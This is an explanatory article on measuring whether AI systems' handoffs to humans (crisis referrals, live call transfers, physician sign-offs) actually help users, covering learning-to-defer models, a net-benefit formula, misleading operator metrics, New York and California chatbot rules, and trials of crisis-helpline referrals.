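# Measuring whether AI-to-human handoffs leave users better off

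## What a handoff is and why it is presumed safe

A handoff is any point at which an AI system passes a user or a decision to a person. Operators of public-facing AI systems usually arrange handoffs for cases the system should not settle alone. Suppose a man tells a health chatbot that his chest has felt tight since the morning. The chatbot replies that chest pain can be serious and that he should see a doctor, and he closes the window. The operator logs the conversation as a success because the chatbot recognized a dangerous symptom and did not try to treat it.

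The advice was sound. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* also advises people with chest pain to seek care directly and not to rely on a chatbot alone. But the log ends when the chat window closed, so it doesn't show whether the man went to an emergency department within the hour or took an antacid and went to bed. Some safety tests also stop at the end of the conversation. The one described in AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* compares a chatbot's replies with the urgency levels that three physicians assigned, and Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, grades whether a reply to a message about suicide is appropriate. To know whether the handoff left the man better off, an operator has to measure what happened afterward.

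### Three kinds of handoff

In a referral, the system tells the user where to go, and the user must make contact alone. The chest-pain reply is a referral, and so are the crisis messages in the large chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, when the company's systems detect signs of distress, a small message offers local helplines that the user can reach with one click. The helplines are independent organisations, and OpenAI does not monitor their conversations with users. Similarly, Anthropic uses a classifier, a small model that scans the conversation for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. A banner then points the user to services from a network that spans more than 170 countries.

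In a live transfer, a person takes over within the same conversation or call. AWS's *Amazon Connect Health* describes a telephone agent for clinics that books appointments and takes requests for repeat medication. Requests for controlled substances and consultations about medication always go to a pharmacist. If a caller needs a person for any other reason, the agent transfers the call to staff and passes on the context so that the caller does not have to start again. This is the vendor's account of the design, and a clinic would want to check how often it works that way.

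In a sign-off, a person must approve or change what the AI proposes before it takes effect. Utah is piloting this with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. State and federal law would otherwise bar an AI program from handling prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In the opening phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The planned later phases would move the review to shortly after the prescription goes out, and then limit it to a random sample. These later reviews keep a physician involved but are not sign-offs in the strict sense, because the renewal takes effect before anyone has looked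 at it.

Researchers have also studied sign-offs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tests a design in which an AI takes the patient's history without giving individual medical advice, and a clinician later reviews the notes and the message to the patient.

The receiver is the person who takes over the case or reviews the proposal. One product can contain more than one kind of handoff. The Utah pilot is based on sign-off, but its AI must also escalate an encounter to a physician if it falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. A patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any time.

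### The deferral policy

Every handoff follows a deferral policy, a rule that decides which cases the AI keeps and which go to a person. The policy can be fixed, like the rule that sends every controlled-substance request to a pharmacist, or it can depend on a score. To score a case, the system estimates how likely its own answer is to be wrong, or how much better a person would do. It hands the case over when the score passes a set level, called the deferral threshold. Raising the threshold sends fewer cases to people.

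The same thing in symbols needs three functions. Write x for what the AI can see of a case and z for whatever else a person could find out, such as the result of a physical examination. The AI's answer is f(x) and the human's answer is h(x, z). The rule g(x) takes the value 0 when the AI keeps the case and 1 when the case goes to the human. Then:

decision = f(x) if g(x) = 0

decision = h(x, z) if g(x) = 1

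*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) calls the triplet (f, g, h) a deferring system, or human-AI team. If the policy g uses a score k(x) and a threshold t, then g(x) = 1, meaning the case goes to a human, whenever k(x) is above t. A clinic with enough staff to handle a tenth of its cases would set t so that about a tenth of a trial batch scored above it.

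*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) traces the idea of letting a machine decline to answer to papers by C. Chow from 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between errors and refusals. In this older framework, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and a refusal carries a fixed penalty c. The system should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). With c at 0.1, it answers only when it is more than 90 percent confident. The formula leaves out the human, so the penalty for a refusal is the same whether the next person to see the case is a specialist or a trainee.

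Madras and his co-authors put the human in. They replaced the fixed cost with the human's own error on the case, so that the quantity to minimise became the average over all cases of:

(1 − g(x)) · loss(f(x), y) + g(x) · loss(h(x, z), y)

Here y is the correct answer and "loss" is a penalty for being wrong. Madras and colleagues called this learning to defer in a 2018 paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They proved that, for a suitable choice of penalties, the new objective is equivalent to the old one if the human's loss is the same on every case, which it seldom is in practice. Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on tumours without pigment. The old rule sends those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising unpigmented melanoma, the patient does better when the model keeps the case despite its uncertainty. Conversely,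 if the doctor knows a disease well, the model should pass on more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

The paper that started this line of research already contained the main reason for caution about handoffs, which is that passing a case on helps only if the receiver does better with it. As Palomba and colleagues point out, later studies have mostly measured success by the final accuracy of the human-AI team, which is the share of cases decided correctly by whichever of the two made the decision. This is a reasonable measure, but it depends on somebody making a decision. Madras and colleagues assumed that a decision-maker eventually decides every case, and in their experiments a second classifier with some extra information stood in for the human.

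Deferral research also often assumes that the human is reliable and performs equally well whichever cases the policy sends, as Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) observe in *Too Much of the Same*. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds that existing methods treat human performance as constant over time and so ignore fatigue. In recent work on language models, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) relax some of the usual assumptions in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by letting deferred cases pile up in a queue. Their best policy defers a case when the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it will cause. The experts in their model still always give the correct answer.

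The notation fits a live transfer well because the human takes over and decides. It fits sign-offs and referrals less well. In a sign-off, the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, so the human function is h(x, z, f(x)), which could be just a copy of f(x). In a referral, g(x) = 1 produces only an instruction to the user. If the user does not follow it, there is no h, and the formula has no term for that case.

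### Why a handoff looks safe

Both sides of a dispute over Utah's Doctronic pilot presumed that a physician's approval makes a prescription renewal safe. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that patients who keep refilling medication without an assessment can stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years, and that refills require a physician's authorisation for a reason. The Utah Department of Commerce declined, replying that a physician was already reviewing every refill decision, "ensuring the program is already operating safely at the standard of care". About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that the office did not yet have robust evidence on benefits, since it had scheduled most outcome measures for later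 phases.

Still, one good reason for the presumption is that the receiver may know more than the AI. A doctor can examine the man with chest pain, record the electrical activity of his heart and test his blood for signs of damage. These findings are the z in the notation. With them, a doctor who reasons no better than the AI from the same description may still reach a better decision.

The receiver can also act. A chatbot produces text, whereas a doctor can admit a patient to hospital. A crisis counsellor can work through a safety plan with a caller and, in the rare case of immediate danger, call the emergency services. This argument would hold even if the AI had better judgement than the human, for example if it diagnosed heart attacks more accurately than any cardiologist but could not treat them.

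Handoffs are also presumed safe because a human takes responsibility for the decision. A physician who approves a prescription can lose their licence, which gives the physician a reason to take care and the patient somewhere to complain. This seems the weakest of these reasons, because a handoff can also make it unclear who decided. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists ambiguous accountability among the risks when a model and a human share decisions.

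The last reason is that the AI avoids a mistake it was likely to make. A good deferral policy hands off the cases the AI most often gets wrong, so the receiver can do better than the AI without being especially accurate. An unnecessary visit to a doctor takes up the man's afternoon and perhaps some of his money, while a missed heart attack may kill him, so even a modest chance that the doctor finds something justifies sending him. Sometimes withholding an answer is itself a benefit. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources instead. The refusal may prevent harm even if the user never contacts the helpline.

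That benefit is complete at the moment of the handoff, but the user gets the others only once the receiver has the case and provides them.

### Five conditions

The presumption therefore rests on five conditions, and an evaluator can measure each of them.

1. The policy passes on the right cases. These are the ones in which a person would do better than the AI. A policy can fail by reassuring a man who is having a heart attack, or by sending a man with a pulled muscle to fill a place in the emergency department. To measure it, clinicians can judge a sample of cases without seeing what the AI did with them. The sample has to include cases the AI kept, or the wrongly reassured man will never turn up in it.

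2. The user arrives. The measure is the reach rate, the share of handed-off users who get to a person able to help within a stated time. In a referral this depends largely on the user. In a live transfer the caller may hang up while waiting. In a sign-off the decision goes to the reviewer automatically, though the user may have to wait for it.

3. The facts arrive. The doctor needs to learn when the pain began and what else the man told the chatbot. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sends a helpline any part of the user's conversation. This protects privacy, and it also means that the user has to tell the story again. An evaluator can list the facts in the conversation that bear on the decision and count how many of them the receiver had when deciding.

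4. The receiver improves on the AI. What matters here is whether h was better than f on the same case, so the operator has to store the answer the AI would have given and score both answers against what later proved correct. For a sign-off it also helps to know how often reviewers change the proposal, and whether their changes are corrections or new errors.

5. The problem is solved. A correct diagnosis that leads to no treatment leaves the man where he started. Here the evaluator has to follow the user and find out whether the pain went away or whether he came back with the same complaint.

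Shortfalls at each step compound. If, for illustration, each of the five conditions held in 80 percent of the handed-off cases where the earlier ones held, all five would hold in about 33 percent of handed-off cases (0.8⁵), although no single figure on the operator's dashboard would look alarming.

The conditions also affect one another, so improving the first can worsen the second and the fourth. An operator who lowers the deferral threshold will catch more of the cases that need a person, but the extra cases lengthen the queue that Saketos and colleagues model. Some callers will then give up before anyone answers, and receivers who try to keep pace will have less time for each case.

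The evaluator also can't measure only whether the problem was solved, because some chest pain passes without a doctor. If a man ignored the chatbot's advice to see one and felt well the next morning, his case would count as solved even though the handoff didn't cause his recovery.

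## Define "better off" and choose what to compare the handoff with

Before collecting any data, an evaluator has to choose what counts as being better off and what the user would have got instead of the handoff. Changing either choice can turn the same policy from a success into a failure, so an operator who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a combination that makes the policy look successful.

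### The outcome

When an AI sends someone to a doctor, health is the obvious outcome to measure, because the handoff is meant to protect it. How long to follow the patient depends on the condition. A month is probably enough for chest pain, but medication problems may need longer, as the Utah Medical Licensing Board worried about patients staying on the wrong medication for months or years. Serious harm is rare, which makes a difference hard to detect. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 users with a given complaint would come to serious harm if the AI carried on, and the handoff halves that number. A trial would need about 23,500 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5 percent significance level. Most operators will have to settle for a more immediate outcome, such as whether the patients who needed urgent treatment got it in time.

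Money is much easier to check, since a refund leaves a record and a dollar means the same thing in every case. It suits customer service. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that New York City wants new rules partly because of billing errors, unauthorised charges and refunds that customers can't obtain. The evaluator should wait until the money is in the customer's account, which may take one or two billing cycles, rather than count a refund when an agent promises it.

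Many problems, such as a locked account or an appointment that needs moving, involve neither illness nor money. The evaluator can check whether such a problem was solved, as long as somebody wrote down what it was at the time of the handoff. Otherwise staff can record a narrower problem that they did solve. Repeat contact is a sign of failure that is easy to measure, but the evaluator has to track it for longer than the repair takes. If a replacement card takes a week to arrive, a customer who has not called back after three days may still be waiting for it.

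Time is worth measuring because users lose it even when everything else goes well. Consumers often spend hours in automated systems without getting meaningful help, according to the office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote a new California law on customer-service chatbots. Time should be measured from the first contact to the solution, including every repeat call. It is a poor outcome measure on its own because giving up is the quickest way to finish.

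When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, their distress matters in itself, and it can change within a single conversation. An evaluator can ask about it at the start, at the end and again some days later, since relief from talking to somebody may not last. The last answer is the hardest to get, because people in the worst state may be the least likely to reply, and an operator that has promised privacy may have no way to contact them.

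Another measure is the user's own judgement. Users know what they wanted, and they notice things that nobody thought to measure, such as a counsellor who didn't believe them. But the man with chest pain may be pleased with a doctor who wrongly reassures him. He also can't know what would have happened if the chatbot had kept his case. His opinion is more useful a month later, when he knows how things turned out.

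A sensible plan is to name in advance the main outcome the handoff is meant to improve, and to report time and distress beside it as downsides. An operator who tests all six outcomes and reports the best could easily mistake chance for a real effect. If a handoff had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶) that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level.

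### Everyone handed off counts

Whichever outcome the evaluator chooses, they have to measure it in everyone the policy handed off, including those who never reached a person. Medical researchers follow a similar rule in trials, called intention to treat. They analyse patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the medicine. The rule applies here for the same reason, which is that the operator controls the handoff but not who reaches a person.

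Suppose a chatbot hands off 1,000 users, 400 of them reach a person, and the person solves the problem for 320. Staff will see a success rate of 80 percent. The operator then tries to contact the 600 who never reached a person. It hears from 200, and 50 of them say the problem is gone. That makes 370 known successes among the 1,000, and 400 users whose outcomes are unknown.

This is loss to follow-up, and it biases the result if the missing users differ from the rest. They may well differ, since some people don't reply because they no longer need help and others because they are too ill to answer. The honest course is to report the success rate as a range. The rate is 37 percent if all 400 still have the problem and 77 percent if all 400 have solved it. A range this wide is of little use, except to show that the operator should spend money on finding more of the missing users before spending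 any on the policy.

### The comparison

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same user without the handoff, but this definition doesn't specify what the user would have had instead. Suppose a retailer's chatbot hands every disputed charge to a staff member, and 40 of every 100 customers get their money back.

The usual comparison is with the AI continuing alone. Brinsa cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which customers who used a chatbot got billing disputes resolved 17 percent of the time. If this retailer's chatbot would have done about as well, the handoff gains 23 refunds per 100 customers. In the same survey, customers got returns and cancellations resolved 58 percent of the time, so a handoff that settled only 40 in 100 of those would leave customers worse off. The operator therefore needs a separate comparison for each type of case. The 17 percent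 also doesn't show that a person would do better, since billing disputes may be harder for anyone to settle.

A customer might instead have spoken to a human from the start. Nobody would then have dropped out between the chatbot and the staff member or had to tell their story twice. If 55 in 100 customers would have got their money back (an invented figure, like the others that follow), the handoff results in 15 fewer refunds per 100 customers. This is the right comparison for a clinic deciding whether to have an AI answer its phone first, but the clinic would have to allow for longer queues if staff took every call.

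The AI could also refer the customer to a person and keep working on the claim while the customer waited, so those who never got through would still have the chatbot's help. If that produced 45 refunds, the handoff would result in 5 fewer refunds than this alternative. Evaluators can easily overlook this option because the deferral rule g(x) has no value for it. The option matters a good deal for crisis referrals, where a chatbot can offer a helpline without ending the conversation. Whether it should is an empirical question, because a user who finds the chatbot comforting may put off the call, and the chatbot may handle the rest of the conversation badly.

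Finally, the handoff can be compared with no help at all. If 10 in 100 customers would have persuaded their bank to reverse the charge, the handoff gains 30 refunds per 100 customers. This comparison is fair for a service used at three in the morning by people with nowhere else to turn. But it is the easiest test to pass, so an operator that reports only this comparison has shown little about its deferral policy.

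Forty refunds can thus be a gain of 30 or a loss of 15, depending on the comparison. The best comparison is with what the operator would do if it dropped the handoff. For a deferral policy, that usually means letting the AI continue, so the formula below uses that comparison.

### The net-benefit formula

The calculation puts the outcome on a scale of harm, such as dollars lost or days of illness, and averages it over the users handed off:

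net change in harm = r · H(reached) + (1 − r) · H(not reached) − H(AI) + W

A negative result means that the handoff leaves users better off on average.

Here r is the reach rate, which counts only users who reach a person able to help. That condition excludes many conversations. Brinsa describes a representative who takes the complaint but can't reverse the charge or get hold of anyone who can. A customer who reaches that representative should not count towards r.

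H(reached) is the average harm among users who reach such a person, including harm from that person's mistakes and from the wait. H(not reached) is the average harm among everyone else, from the man who took an antacid and felt better to the man who had a heart attack at home.

H(AI) is the average harm that the whole handed-off group would have suffered if the AI had carried on. Nobody can observe this for users who were handed off, so the evaluator has to estimate it, for instance from similar users whose cases were randomly chosen to stay with the AI. To make a different comparison, the evaluator replaces H(AI) with the harm expected if a human had handled the case from the start, if the AI had carried on while also making a referral, or if the user had received no help.

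W is the extra harm to other people who wait longer because the handed-off users joined the queue. The evaluator divides the total harm by the number of handed-off users to put W on the same scale as the other terms. W is zero when staff are idle. On a crisis line with no spare counsellors, it could be the largest term, and the people harmed may never have used the AI.

The formula shows when a handoff can't hurt. Suppose that users who don't reach a human do as well as they would have if the AI had carried on with everyone, so that H(not reached) equals H(AI), and that nobody else waits longer. The net change is then r · (H(reached) − H(AI)). The handoff therefore helps as long as users who reach a human do better than they would have with the AI, even if only one in fifty reaches one.

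But a user who has lost the AI's help and found no person may well be worse off than before. In that case the policy needs a minimum reach rate. If reaching a person does reduce harm, rearranging the formula gives:

r > (H(not reached) − H(AI) + W) / (H(not reached) − H(reached))

When H(reached) plus W is greater than H(AI), the right-hand side exceeds 1 and no reach rate is high enough, because the handoff does more harm than good even for a user who gets through. The minimum is only a guide, because users who arrive today may be more determined or less ill than those who don't. If so, a reminder that raises r will also change both averages.

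The queueing model by Saketos and colleagues is a special case in which r is 1, so it leaves out users who never arrive, the most likely way for a referral to fail.

### Measures that can reward a harmful policy

Few operators know all these terms. Every metric commonly found on their dashboards can improve while harm to users increases.

The containment rate, the share of conversations that end without a person taking part, is the clearest example. An operator can raise it by hiding the button that calls a member of staff. Some customers will then solve the problem with the chatbot and others will give up, but, as Brinsa points out, the dashboard counts both as successes. Vendors may also benefit from a high rate. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer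 Service Handoffs* (2026). This spares buyers from paying for failed automation, but it also means that Zendesk earns more when fewer conversations reach a person.

New York City has proposed rules that would add a second measure alongside containment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published them on October 20, 2026, and they are still a draft. Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) gives December as the end of public comment. According to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026), automated systems would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", and businesses would have to let customers talk to a person instead.

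Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, summarises the duty as connecting people to a human quickly when the chatbot can't do what they ask. On Brinsa's reading of the draft, the duty is looser than that. A business should offer a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in line for a person and gives an estimated wait. But if nobody is free or the line is unreasonably long, the business may instead offer one of seven alternatives, among them an email address, a contact form or a callback with a stated timeframe. A business that offers no route to a person is presumed to be breaking the rule, though it can try to prove otherwise. Violators would owe customers restitution, plus fines from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for repeat offenders.

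At least once a year, businesses would have to count the interactions resolved without a transfer and those involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Reporting both is better than reporting containment alone, because the second count rises if a chatbot wears people down and they come back the next day. The usefulness of the first count depends on who decides that an interaction was "resolved", since a business that applies the word to every chat without a transfer is just reporting its containment rate.

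The 72-hour count also misses the customer who comes back on the fifth day because a promised refund hasn't appeared, and anyone who gives up for good. Brinsa recounts a public comment in which a New Yorker told the city that three hours in a sweltering traffic jam would be better than returning a missed call from the pharmacy. The caller had to shout at an automated system for over four minutes to leave a message there. If that person never calls again, the pharmacy has no interaction to count.

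The draft comes close to calling for a reach rate. According to the summary on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the draft's logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative. The logs would not show whether the person then corrected the charge or made the promised call.

The escalation rate, the share of conversations the AI passes to a person, is also hard to interpret because neither a high nor a low rate is clearly good. A retailer may want it low to save money, while a health service may treat a high rate as proof of caution. Suppose a clinic's AI transfers every caller who mentions pain. The clinic will look very cautious, but a man having a heart attack will wait behind a dozen callers with pulled muscles. The formula includes his wait in W, but the escalation rate omits it.

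Satisfaction scores usually come from users who answer a survey, which the operator often sends only after they have talked to staff. Suppose 1,000 users are handed off, 400 reach a person, 100 of those answer the survey, and 90 say they are satisfied. The operator can advertise 90 percent satisfaction even though only 9 percent of the users it handed off said they were satisfied. It could also keep the score high by having staff promise every user a refund and sending the survey before users can tell whether the money has arrived.

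Waiting time is closer to something users care about, and California chose to regulate it. Assembly Bill 1609, which the governor approved on September 28, 2026, applies from January 1, 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces, requires these businesses to provide a simple way to ask for a human agent during regular business hours. They must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to schedule a specific time within one business day for an agent to call or connect. After that, they must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

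The legal waiting time runs from when the customer asks for a person until an agent connects, so the law doesn't limit how long someone spends with the chatbot before asking. An agent is any natural person who provides customer service or support for the business, even if they have no power to fix anything. A firm could therefore comply, and have very short waiting times, by hiring people who answer within a minute but only apologise and take a message. A firm could also make its average wait look short by counting only answered calls, which leaves out customers who hang up in frustration.

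The law does not require businesses to report waiting times or record whether the problem was solved. Earlier versions of the bill, described in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), limited waits to 5 minutes and required a complaints process for customers who could not get help from an agent. The legislature dropped both. Losing the complaints process may matter more for evaluation, because complaints would have provided some record of the people who never got through. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a later version would have required businesses to give customers an estimate of the wait, but the final text doesn't include that either.

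The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the 5-minute requirement too rigid. A firm that has to answer everyone quickly at the busiest hour must either pay for staff who are idle the rest of the day or take people off other work, such as processing the refunds that earlier callers are waiting for. Taking people off other work moves the harm into W.

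The exemptions also fit poorly with the reasons for the law. Assemblymember Zbur's office said that delays in reaching a representative can affect access to medications and health care. Yet the law exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointment scheduling, referrals and billing. Businesses covered by the state's rule on pharmacists' duty to advise patients can comply by returning a call within one business hour.

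The number of referrals displayed is the weakest of the usual measures. An operator can raise that number by showing a helpline banner whenever a user mentions feeling low. Users who see the banner every evening may learn to close it without reading it, even when they need it. The count is also the same whether one user sees the banner twenty times or twenty users each see it once.

California will nevertheless collect this number under *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The bill excludes bots used only for customer service. Operators must have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. From July 1, 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report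 with their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and the number of referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

If an operator's figure doubles, the cause could be more users in distress, a more sensitive classifier or more banners per user, and the report won't show which. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis from the California Legislature, required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts. The office could at least have compared that number with the number of notifications to check whether operators were sending a referral each time they detected a risk. That version also required regular independent third-party audits. The enacted law includes neither requirement, although operators must still use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

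Operators also can't add anything else to the report. By law, it "shall include only the information listed" and can't contain identifiers or personal information. The ban on identifiers protects people at a very vulnerable moment, but the law also excludes the total number of users who clicked through to a helpline, which would identify nobody. Operators can still publish such totals elsewhere.

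## Check whether people referred to crisis services reach them

California's count of referral notifications will not show how many users then talked to a counsellor. This reach rate is unusually hard to measure for crisis referrals. The user contacts the service alone, perhaps from another phone, and the counsellor may never learn that a chatbot suggested the call. Many crisis services also promise anonymity. If a chatbot operator persuaded a helpline to collect callers' names, the data would be better, but some people would probably stop calling.

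### Clicks, messages and calls

Clicks on the helpline's link are the easiest thing to count, and an operator can do it without identifying anyone. But a click shows only that someone opened a page. They may have closed it at once or given up while waiting for a counsellor. Someone who reads the number on the screen and dials it on another phone produces no click. The click rate can therefore be higher or lower than the share of people who get through to the helpline, and the operator can't tell which.

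Research on search engines has the same difficulty. Google and Bing show a notice with a helpline's details when someone searches for certain suicide-related terms. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, examined what people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan searched for afterwards. Among people who clicked the notice, 38.6 percent later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1 percent of those who did not click. Chance could easily produce a difference that small (P = .42). At the time, Google showed the notices in all four places and Bing only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the researchers also compared the two search engines. They found no significant difference in later searches anywhere.

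This is weak evidence for or against the notices. The notices are meant to get people to call a helpline, and the data don't record calls. People who click on a notice also probably differ from people who don't, and someone who called and felt better might still search again.

A follow-up message can cover calls made from any phone and whether they helped. Its main weakness is that many people don't answer. In a trial on the app Koko, described below, only 41.3 percent answered. Those who didn't were somewhat more likely to be at high risk than those who did (50.6 percent against 45.8 percent), though this difference could be due to chance. Some people who didn't call may also say they did because they feel they should have.

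Choosing when to send the follow-up message is also difficult. A message sent after one hour misses people who call the next morning, but one sent after a week may get few replies. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, reviewed 33 studies, including one from Quebec in which the researchers had one-week outcomes for only 8.7 percent of the original callers.

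With an outbound call, the user doesn't have to make first contact. *Psychological distress over time among adolescent Soluna users* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2026) followed 232 users, aged 14 to 17, of a free mental health app in California. If a participant's survey answers suggested any risk of self-harm, a trained member of the research team texted and then phoned them, trying a second time within 24 hours if nobody picked up. The first survey flagged 140 participants. The team could not reach 43 of them, another 30 replied that the flag was a mistake, and the remaining 67 (48 percent of those flagged) had a risk assessment with a team member.

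These were good conditions for reaching people, because the participants had volunteered, had given their phone numbers and knew that somebody would call. Most chatbot operators would have to collect phone numbers before they could call anyone. Almost any answer above zero on the questions about suicide triggered the flag. None of the 67 turned out to be in imminent danger, but nobody knows whether that was true of the 43.

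The Koko trial gives a reason to be cautious about dropping the 30 people who reported a mistake, which would raise the rate to 61 percent. Among users in that trial who said the system had wrongly flagged them and who answered the follow-up, 40.7 percent reported using a crisis service.

Outbound calls can also affect what people disclose. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, point out that people who know a worrying answer will prompt a phone call may play down their suicidal thoughts or stop answering questions. An operator's reach rate could then rise because the most reluctant users had learned to avoid being flagged.

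Matching records avoids some of these problems, such as relying on people's memory. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of the US Veterans Crisis Line that linked calls made in 2010 with medical files from the veterans' health system. Among 13,444 callers with a referral, 91 percent of those who had used the system before came in for care in person within seven days, as did 71 percent of those who had not. But linking records requires knowing who called. Also, about nine in ten of these callers were already patients, so some would have come in anyway.

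The operator of a general-purpose chatbot has no such files. A workable substitute might be for a helpline to give the operator a dedicated phone number and web link, and report only monthly totals: how many people used them, how many got through to a counsellor, and how long they waited. This would show the share of people who reached a counsellor without naming anyone. It would miss people who found the helpline another way, and it could not show whether the same person called five times.

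A connected call should count towards the reach rate only if the person who answers can help. In one study that Hoffberg and colleagues review, observers silently monitored 1,431 calls to a US network and judged that the helpers fell below minimum standards in 15.6 percent of them, for example by showing no empathy.

### Two trials of a short exchange about barriers

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short automated exchange could get more people to use a crisis referral. On Koko, anonymous users posted about stressful situations and other users replied. The software randomly assigned each new user to one of two groups. A classifier, with help from human moderators in doubtful cases, later flagged 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis.

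All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. The 805 in the control group then carried on using the app. The 775 in the treatment group first had to say how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" then carried on too, so that nothing would delay them from contacting a helpline. The rest could pick from a menu of reasons for not getting in touch and read a few sentences in reply. For example, someone who feared that a helpline would send the police could read that this happens in less than 1 percent of cases.

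Some hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9 percent of the treatment group (159 of 325) said yes, compared with 39.8 percent of the control group (130 of 327). This is a relative increase of 23 percent, or about one extra person for every 11 who answered. Counting nonrespondents as not having used a service lowers the rates to 20.5 and 16.1 percent, a difference of about one extra person for every 23 flagged.

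That would be a good result for a few sentences of text if the reports are accurate, but nobody checked them against the services' records. The researchers don't know which service roughly two in five of those who said yes had tried, and "trying" a service could mean opening its website. Robert Morris, one of the three researchers, co-founded Koko.

The trial also shows that what people say when they first see a referral is a poor guide to whether they will use it. Among those in the treatment group who answered the follow-up, only 21.8 percent had said they were very likely to use the services, and 69.0 percent of these reported doing so. But 43.3 percent of those who had said they were not likely to use the services also reported using one. Because this group was much larger, it accounted for about 110 of the 159 people who reported using a service.

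A similar exchange was less successful in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), a study on the website of 113, the Dutch national helpline. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. Some 70 percent score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10 percent go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

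The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts to two groups, leaving out those who already said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Both groups had to say why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. One group then read a message that answered their reason, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other group read general advice. On the last screen, everyone chose between a button to leave and a button for the helpline.

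In the group with the tailored message, 33.1 percent of the 369 people who finished chose the helpline, compared with 35.7 percent of 403 in the control group. But the message raised people's stated likelihood of contacting the helpline later, to an average of 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 in the control group. Both groups had started at about 2.4. Because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not find out whether anyone later contacted it.

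Both results could be right, because the trials made different comparisons. The Dutch control group also had to name what was holding them back, whereas Koko's control group only saw the list. If thinking about the obstacle helps, only Koko's trial could detect the effect. The Dutch figures weakly support this explanation, since about a third of both groups chose the helpline, while fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers open the contact page. However, the participants had volunteered for research, and having to choose between two buttons on the last screen may have raised that share more than the question did.

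The studies also measured different outcomes. Koko's question covered several hours, while the Dutch team recorded a single choice users made moments after reading the message. If a message leads someone to call the next day, only a later question can detect that call. But politeness may have inflated Koko's figure, since people may be more likely to say they called when a bot has just tried to persuade them. This is a serious worry because stated intentions rose in the Dutch trial while clicks did not.

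The two exchanges also dealt with different obstacles. Koko's messages mostly corrected misunderstandings about crisis services. Its designers left out one of the most common reasons for not contacting one, that the person was not in danger and could cope alone, because they could not know whether the person was wrong. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was similar, that people thought their problems were not serious enough. A few sentences can probably correct a false belief about the police more easily than they can change how people judge their own problems.

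Chance could also explain much of the gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for Koko's relative rise runs from 3 to 46 percent. The Dutch figures fit anything from a fall of about 24 percent to a rise of about 13 percent. A true rise of 5 or 10 percent would be consistent with both trials, and an operator planning to add such an exchange should probably expect no more than that.

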